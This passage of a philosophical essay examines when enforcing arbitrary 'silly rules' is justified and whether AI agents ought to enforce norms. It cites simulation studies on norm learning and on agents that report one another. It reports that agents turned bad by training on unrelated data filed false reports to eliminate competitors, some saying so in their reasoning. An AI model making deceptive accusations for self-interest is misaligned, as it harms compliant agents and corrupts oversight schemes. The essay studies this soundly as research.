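Punishing a violation of a silly rule might meet the condition about wrongdoing, if Valentini is right that breaking a permissible norm is wrong. But punishment meant only to inform onlookers, or to give the punisher practice, does not aim to improve the violator. So on Radzik's view, the benefits the silly-rules argument identifies cannot justify punishing anyone, although they may be welcome side effects of a punishment she would allow for other reasons.

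Messina finds her too cautious. When someone who will never repent has done something terrible, the seriousness of the wrong, the need for deterrence and the victim's standing may together justify punishing him anyway. Refusing to punish him would sacrifice the victim's interests to his. The objection is convincing for serious wrongs, but it depends on there being a victim. Nobody suffers a material loss when someone breaks a silly rule, so the objection gives little support to punishing the rule-breaker for the sake of onlookers.

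Social punishment has practical problems too. The accused seldom gets a fair hearing, punishers may have ulterior motives, and the punishment often harms other people as well. Public punishment also tends to become disproportionate because one rebuke provokes others. This is especially awkward for the silly-rules argument, which depends on people seeing the punishment. A rebuke in front of fifty people informs all of them, but any of them may then add their own.

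### Three cases

#### A funeral dress code

In a town where mourners wear black, a guest wears red to a funeral. Most people own something dark, everyone attends funerals, and a quiet word is usually enough to enforce the rule. Consequentialists can therefore approve of the rule even if it only slightly increases people's confidence that rules will be enforced. They will also count the family's distress at seeing red, which the definition of a silly rule leaves out.

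Valentini's principle gives the guest a clear reason to wear black, because the family's commitment is sincere and especially important to them that day. The objection about means has little force, since the guest will one day be a mourner too. Radzik's conditions allow a rebuke meant to get an apology if the guest knew the custom and ignored it. None of this would justify humiliating her, or turning away someone too poor to buy black clothes. Even Devlin would require much more than majority dislike before using the law.

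#### Compulsory head covering for women

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a head covering as their example of a silly rule, but do not say who must wear it. Suppose the rule applies only to women, and those who refuse face fines, job loss or violence. Many women cover their heads willingly and may lose nothing by the rule, so the problem is that it compels those who object.

A consequentialist will notice that only women have to obey the rule and that some of them lose a great deal. The group could also get the same information from a light rule that binds everyone. But if the mourners' distress counted in favour of the funeral code, the distress of people offended by uncovered hair has to count here. With enough offended people, the total could favour enforcement. A consequentialist can answer that people would get used to uncovered hair, or that fear and lost jobs are much worse than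 offence, but these are empirical claims that might be false in some society.

Devlin's theory could also allow the law to require women to cover their hair. If ordinary people strongly condemned uncovered hair and had calmly judged it harmful to society, he would weigh that against the women's freedom, and he sets no theoretical limit on what the law may enforce. Hart would ask for evidence of the harm.

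The other views give a firmer answer. Valentini's reasoning about caste implies that a norm that treats women as subordinate creates no duty to obey, however devout its supporters are. A religious norm faces a further objection, since Valentini holds that Catholics may not require non-Catholics to practise Catholicism. (A visitor who covers her head in a place of worship is in a different position, much like the visitor to the temple.) A woman who rejects the rule has not accepted it in exchange for protection, so punishing her for the benefit of onlookers uses her merely as a means. If she has done nothing wrong, Radzik's first condition is not met, so nobody may punish her.

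#### A taboo that deprives pregnant women of protein

Suppose a village forbids pregnant women to eat meat, fish and eggs, and there is little other protein. The rule endangers the health of the women and their children. A consequentialist can reject it even if too few women are pregnant at any time to change the village's average welfare much, since the villagers would get the same information and practice from a taboo that forbade everyone to eat one kind of berry. Pregnant women could then eat the protein they need.

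Such a taboo may have a use that nobody has identified, like the ash in the maize. Some fish, for example, contain toxins that are dangerous in pregnancy. The possibility of a hidden use is a good reason to investigate the rule before dismissing it, and to keep any part that turns out to protect mothers or children. But it only weakly supports enforcing the whole rule in the meantime, because the harm from going hungry is much more certain than the possible benefit.

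Many of the women may support the taboo. Valentini discusses a similar case: some South Asian women support norms that put the nutritional needs of their husbands and sons before their own. Several commentators regard this support as coerced because it develops under oppressive relations between men and women. Even if such support were authentic, the taboo would be too great a burden on any woman who did not support it. Her child has not accepted the taboo either. Fair warning, which distinguished punishment from telishment, also does little for a woman who can avoid the sanction only by going without food she needs.

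The woman may reasonably obey to avoid punishment, and nobody should blame her for it, but each neighbour who punishes her for disobeying helps keep the taboo in force. Introducing such a rule today would be indefensible on any of these views.

### Where the positions meet and where they part

Someone who enforces a silly rule has little to fear from any of these positions if all of the following are true:

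- Obeying the rule and suffering the sanction both cost the target little.
- The people bound by the rule share in the protection it is supposed to support.
- They accept the rule, or could refuse it or leave without serious loss.
- The rule is public, and the person punished really broke it.
- No less burdensome rule would do as well.
- The enforcer wants the violator to put things right, and is not just making a show of her.

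Of the three rules, only the funeral code can meet all six conditions. Where the conditions hold, step (6) is sound, mainly because the targets have so little to complain about and hardly at all because of the size of the benefit to the group.

The positions differ on whether there is any reason to follow a useless rule when nobody is watching. If a driver stops at a red light on an empty road, a consequentialist will probably think he is wasting his time, while Valentini thinks he has at least a weak reason to stop. A consequentialist can also accept punishing a real violator mainly for the benefit of onlookers, but Radzik cannot.

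The deepest disagreement is about emergencies. Suppose a group is close to violence because its members no longer trust one another to enforce anything, and harshly enforcing a costly rule on a few people would restore that trust. A consequentialist may have to approve, while someone who believes in rights that no benefit can override will refuse. Under Valentini's principle, the few have no duty to go along, because the cost to them is too high. The 2018 simulations are most relevant to such a crisis, since silly rules helped when members had sudden, unfounded doubts. But people are least able to check during a crisis whether their doubts are unfounded, or whether a milder rule would be enough.

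## Whether AI agents should enforce arbitrary rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper for people who build AI systems, and its lessons are mostly about learning rules. A system that learns norms by watching people will see them enforce both dress codes and speed limits. If it treats these as the same kind of rule, it will make two mistakes.

Important rules serve a purpose, so they should differ between places only when there is a reason, while silly rules can differ arbitrarily. A system that learned one town's rules without distinguishing the two kinds would be too confident of finding the same dress code in another town, and not confident enough of finding a speed limit.

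The other mistake is to treat all rules as equally important when a system cannot follow every one. Suppose a delivery robot normally follows 90 silly rules and 10 important ones, and an emergency leaves it able to follow only half of them. If it cuts back equally across all the rules, it drops five important ones. If it can tell which rules are important, it can keep all ten and drop 50 silly ones. Dropping silly rules first is sensible, but it depends on the robot classifying the rules correctly. A kitchen robot that mistook adding ash to maize for a silly custom would drop it first, and people might get pellagra.

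### If agents ignore silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether AI systems should help enforce silly rules. They ask what would happen if many artificial agents ignored such rules, as self-driving cars might among human drivers. In particular, they ask whether people would learn less about one another, as they would in a group with fewer silly rules.

The paper leaves open whether AI agents should enforce silly rules, but an extension of its model gives a rough answer, which depends on whether people can tell machines from human bystanders. Suppose they can, and that half of all bystanders are machines that ignore silly rules. At a density of 0.9, a member normally sees nine silly interactions for every important one. With the machines present, she can learn about her neighbours from only 4.5 of those nine. The effect is modest, much the same as having fewer silly rules,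 with a density of about 0.82.

The effect is worse if she counts machines as people. Suppose 60% of the human bystanders punish every violation, while the machines punish every important violation and no silly ones. Once a fifth of all bystanders are machines, she sees a bystander willing to punish in 48% of silly interactions and 68% of important ones. Because most interactions are silly, the overall rate she sees is exactly 50%. If the share of machines rises any further, that rate settles below 50% and she leaves, even though the machines have made her safer.

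Machines that enforce only silly rules would mislead her in the other direction. Suppose 40% of the people punish, and the machines object to every breach of the dress code but ignore theft. If slightly more than a fifth of bystanders are machines, her tally settles above one half, so she stays in a group where fewer than a third of bystanders would act against a thief.

The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs, and Leibo and colleagues warn that small changes to such numbers can change a model's results dramatically. But the comparison suggests that the main danger is people misreading what machines do. Labelling the machines clearly would remove most of that danger and be easier than teaching every self-driving car to enforce local etiquette.

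### The case for agents that punish

Gillian Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, now take a firmer position in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay written with Rakshit Trivedi for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The three argue that AI agents should take part in third-party punishment. By agents they mean systems that accept a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with little supervision.

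Their main example is an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. They want such agents to refuse business to firms that flout the law, as a conscientious human buyer would. Suppliers obey court orders and keep their contracts partly because other businesses would otherwise refuse to deal with them. If agents replace human buyers and consider only price and quality, suppliers lose some of that incentive.

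This is a good argument for enforcing important rules. The essay's examples include unpaid debts, bribes and false reports to regulators, all of which harm somebody. The retailer's agent has no similar reason to boycott a supplier whose staff dress oddly, since that harms nobody. A defender of machine enforcement for silly rules would still have to argue that it makes the whole system more robust, which the essay does not test.

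Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish two qualities that an agent needs. Normative competence is the ability to work out what a community punishes and to act accordingly. They count an agent as competent if, across many communities, it does almost as well as an agent that knew each community's rules from the start. Normative compliance means following the rules even when nobody would catch a violation, which a competent agent might not do. They measure it by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's settled pattern of behaviour.

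The compliance measure takes the community's classification as given. In the village where everyone must wear a wool coat, an agent scores best by always wearing one, whether or not the rule is fair. The measure may be acceptable for guiding an agent's own conduct, since obeying a pointless rule usually harms nobody else, but it is not enough for deciding whom to punish.

The essay leaves some room for resisting bad norms. In two places the authors write that agents should avoid or take part in "(fair)" punishment, but they do not define fairness. They describe it as an important protection for democracy when citizens refuse to carry out unlawful government decrees and penalise those who go along. They also want an agent to distinguish a breach meant to contest a norm from a mistake, and to tell the person it works for about the negative consequences of a breach. They do not want agents to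 pressure business partners over party politics.

One proposal is for new bodies called Model Specification Institutions to decide what is punishable. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards and produce examples of acceptable behaviour. An agent unsure about a case could consult the institution while it worked. Democratic procedures would determine who sat on these bodies, as they do for juries, so AI developers could not choose the members. A trade association could set one up for its members, and a state could run one to answer questions about the law.

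This would be clearly better than letting each agent guess, and it gives a higher authority some control over costly rules. In the paper's example, the US constitution lets religious groups shun members who dress immodestly but does not let them abuse children. But a jury can accurately report that its community punishes uncovered hair without settling whether the community should. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, make a related point about majorities. If 51% of the people consulted want a robot to follow some norm and it does, the other 49% will think it is behaving badly.

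### What current models can learn

An agent has to know a community's rules before it can enforce them. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) argues that an agent can find them by watching what people punish. Silly rules are a good test of this ability because the agent has to observe them. It can't infer them from what the community needs, though it could guess that there is a rule about sharing food, because any stable group needs one.

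Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer, run by a small language model, into a group of agents that debated difficult exam questions. The group enforced one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the other agents withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." The newcomer had an incentive to learn the norm, since seeing the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate.

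Memory of earlier debates was not enough, even with a much stronger model. The researchers therefore added a component that analysed the group's behaviour and edited the newcomer's draft answers. This helped considerably with many norms, but the results varied widely by norm and model.

They then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the real norm better tended to copy more of these habits. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the newcomer's written description of the norm also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", all of which were habits. Components that tracked punishment reduced the copying but did not stop it. The copying also continued when a word limit made it a disadvantage.

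In NormGym, which simulates cafes and shops, Li and colleagues used stronger models and clearer punishment. A red cross appeared at once on anyone who broke the hidden norm. The 50 norms covered matters such as where people could walk, how they queued and who could take which seat. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm before being tested on new tasks.

Claude Opus 5 finished without a violation only 55.3% of the time. Task difficulty does not explain this, because it completed 95.7% of its tasks' goals. It did nearly as well in places it had not seen before (51.3%), so what it learned was not specific to one room. The figure for humans was 88%, but this overstates typical human performance because it uses the best performance that Li and colleagues observed for each norm. The strongest models did most of their learning in the first 50 steps and improved little afterward, although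 they kept breaking norms and seeing punishment.

Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result than Wynn and colleagues. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still followed six of the eight norms perfectly, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It may have done better because it is a stronger model, or because a red cross identifies a violation more clearly than silence does. The test was also easy, because the model had already mastered all eight norms. So some systems confuse habits with rules, but this is not a fixed limit of language models.

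### Why a confused follower makes a worse enforcer

The newcomer was not asked to punish anyone in either study, but both studies show why punishing would be riskier than obeying. An agent that enforces a pointless habit harms people who have done nothing wrong, whereas copying the habit mostly wastes the agent's own effort.

If the newcomer agent that mistook three habits for part of the norm had to punish violators, it would also punish members who obeyed the real norm. For example, an obedient member who showed each habit independently in half her messages would show all three in only one message in eight on average, so the agent would punish her for the other seven.

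A failure in NormGym would have had worse results. For 56 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within a certain distance of anyone from another social group. During that time it saw other agents come that close 173 times without being punished, but it gave up the belief only after it was punished for a move. If it had been enforcing this norm, it could have punished 173 innocent moves and imposed segregation on a community that had no such rule.

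This example also shows why an agent that learns mainly from its own punishment is poorly prepared to enforce rules. If it wrongly believes that a harmless behaviour is forbidden, it will rarely correct the belief, because it avoids the behaviour and so never learns that it is allowed. If it also punishes others for the behaviour, they may start to avoid it too, so that avoiding it becomes an actual rule.

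### Agents that report one another

An agent that knows the rules may still not enforce them honestly. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated environments. In one, agents competed for users' votes by writing social media posts to market products. In another, chatbots competed to give the answers users preferred. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake whose stock would collapse if they overfished. The norms came from real policies, such as bans on deceptive advertising, so they were not silly rules.

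Agents could report one another, and under the simplest scheme, any report permanently removed the accused agent. Half of the agents in each population were bad. In some runs, the researchers created the bad agents by training a language model on bad medical advice and insecure code. This training did not cover marketing, fishing or reporting.

The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor. As a result, the scheme removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

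In the fishing environment, the same bad agents reported mostly real violators. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. An agent that overfishes takes fish from everybody, so the others want that particular agent gone, whereas a marketing agent gains from removing any rival. This is a problem for enforcing silly rules, because nobody suffers materially when someone breaks one, so a self-interested reporter has no reason to prefer a true accusation to a false one. Even a stake in the outcome doesn't guarantee honesty. When the researchers instead told agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

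Ye and Steinhardt then tried better schemes. The table shows how well each one separated violators from compliant agents when the bad agents came from the unrelated training. A score of 1 means the scheme did no better than removing agents at random.

| Scheme | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
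| Also remove reporters whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing every reporter whose report fails can remove good agents, because they also make mistakes. The last scheme penalizes a single error less. Each agent starts with a reliability of 0.67. If a false report counts three times as much as a true one, and each further false report counts for more, reliability falls to 0.33 after one false report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three, so the system soon ignores an agent that keeps lying. This scheme came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried.

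The result challenges the silly-rules argument's assumption, found in the 2018 model, that a member who is willing to punish is always an asset to the group. In these simulations, some of the most eager punishers were also the worst violators. An onlooker would learn more from an agent's record of accurate reports than from how readily it reports.

Some evidence of enforcement also comes from outside the laboratory. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a month of activity by 148,335 agents there. On one day in February 2026, a scheme for trading tokens produced more than 356,000 machine-readable posts, 96% of everything posted that day. Such posts also appeared in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens.

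Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in these unrelated communities that discussed the flood in ordinary language. About a third of them (305) were complaints, such as one about a feed that was "90% JSON blobs". Complaints also appeared in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the spam but had not received any, which looks like disapproval from third parties.

The complaints about spam on Moltbook are weak evidence that agents enforce norms effectively. Feng and colleagues do not show that the complaints reduced the spam or made the spammers worse off, and nearly two thirds of Moltbook posts received no comments. Agents trained on human writing may also complain about spam because people do. The norm against spam was also not silly, since spam on that scale makes everything else hard to find.

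### When punishing costs almost nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not model machine enforcers in 2018. Machines might seem ideal for enforcing silly rules, because the model favours having a great many of them when signalling is free, and software can issue a warning at almost no cost. The objections below about cost, repeated errors and copies extend the 2018 model and are not its authors' claims.

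#### Less evidence of commitment

A villager who scolds a stranger for his bare head risks a quarrel, so she shows that she will give something up for the rule. A loudspeaker that plays a recorded reprimand carries no such risk, so it shows that its owner has switched on that function but may be little evidence of what the owner would do about a theft. Boyd and his co-authors found that liars can spread when signalling requires too little sacrifice, and few signals require less than an automatic one.

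Easy enforcement also removes a limit on the number of rules, because machines don't get tired of enforcing etiquette as people do. The people who must obey still bear the whole burden of doing so. By the earlier break-even estimate, the more silly rules a group has, the less burdensome each one must be to remain worthwhile. AI enforcement therefore makes it easy to keep adding rules even when each is worthwhile only if following it takes almost no effort.

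An advantage of reliable detection by machines is that punishments could be milder. A sanction slightly worse than obeying is enough to deter someone who expects punishment every time. But an institution that automates its enforcement may leave the old penalties in place. With a penalty of 10 units and a 60% chance of punishment, people ignore any rule that burdens them by more than 6 units. Once punishment is certain, they obey rules that burden them by almost 10.

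#### Copies are not independent witnesses

The 2018 model assumes that each new bystander provides independent evidence. Suppose that half the bystanders in a town are copies of one AI model, and that a member whose confidence has been shaken (with beliefs of 1.2:0.8) sees nine of the copies punish. If she takes them for nine separate people, her estimate of the share of punishers rises from 0.6 to 0.93. But she has learned only how one AI model behaves, and nothing about her human neighbours. Her estimate should be about 0.8, the average of 1 for the copies and 0.6 for the humans.

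The copies can also change together. If the developer releases an update that stops the model from punishing, the true chance that a bystander will punish immediately falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Human punishers seldom all stop on the same day. A group that relies on one model may therefore look very stable and then suddenly become unstable.

People can test a model in ways they cannot test their neighbours. An independent laboratory could stage a thousand simulated thefts and publish what the model did. If the model behaves the same way in use, this would tell people more than watching it enforce a dress code, without anyone having to obey one. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest public records of an agent's past conduct and certificates that verify its behaviour, which could serve the same purpose. The information argument therefore gives very little reason for AI agents to enforce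 silly rules.

The practice argument also gives AI agents little reason to enforce arbitrary rules. Machines can practise in simulation, as the berry agents did, without punishing any real person. If machines took over everyday enforcement, people would get less practice, which would matter if the machines failed.

#### Freezing a rule in place

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether robots that enforce silly rules would make those rules more rigid, changing what they mean and weakening them as signals. The coat village example suggests that they could. With the earlier figures, eleven robots that punished everyone without a coat would keep the villagers wearing coats even after every person had stopped caring about the rule, so the villagers' obedience would show only that the robots were running.

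Coggins and Steinert reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. When people follow a norm they privately dislike, a robot that also follows it makes the norm seem more widely supported, so dissenters are less likely to speak up. A robot also cannot easily tell an ordinary rule-breaker from the first person to abandon an outdated rule. If offices had used robots to enforce formal dress twenty years ago, the robots would have reprimanded the people who were changing the norm. They offer arguments and examples, not experiments, so it is unclear how much robots would discourage dissent.

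A shared public source of rules could reduce this problem. If every machine consulted the same institution, that institution could abolish the coat rule and the machines would stop enforcing it the same day, much faster than human habits usually change. But somebody would still have to notice that the rule had lost its support, and constant obedience makes that harder.

#### The same mistake everywhere

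Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot receptionist that asks visitors to uncover their faces. The request is polite, and most visitors lose nothing by removing a scarf or sunglasses, but some Muslim women would have to choose between their religious practice and entering the building. Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, but it normally leaves the face visible, so the rule would mainly affect women who wear a face veil. A human receptionist might see the problem and let the visitor in. A robot that applies the norm without exception would make the same request of every such woman in every building that used it.

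Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give a harsher, hypothetical example, in which AI moderators strictly enforce a rule against slurs. Members of a minority sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves to express their identity, and the moderators ban them for it. This could plausibly happen if a system matches words without understanding who is speaking to whom.

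A ban on slurs can protect people from abuse. But applying it to a reclaimed slur protects nobody, and the speaker may lose a community that matters to her. The burden falls mainly on the group the rule was meant to protect. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a moderator should ask whether the people affected by a norm could reasonably agree to its enforcement in the case at hand. That is a better test than matching words, though they acknowledge that work on such methods is at an early stage.

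The number of independent judges matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose a user belongs to five forums, and each moderator has a one-in-ten chance of misreading her way of speaking and banning her. If five people moderate the forums and err independently, the chance that all five ban her is one in 100,000. If copies of one model moderate all five and interpret her the same way, the chance is one in ten.
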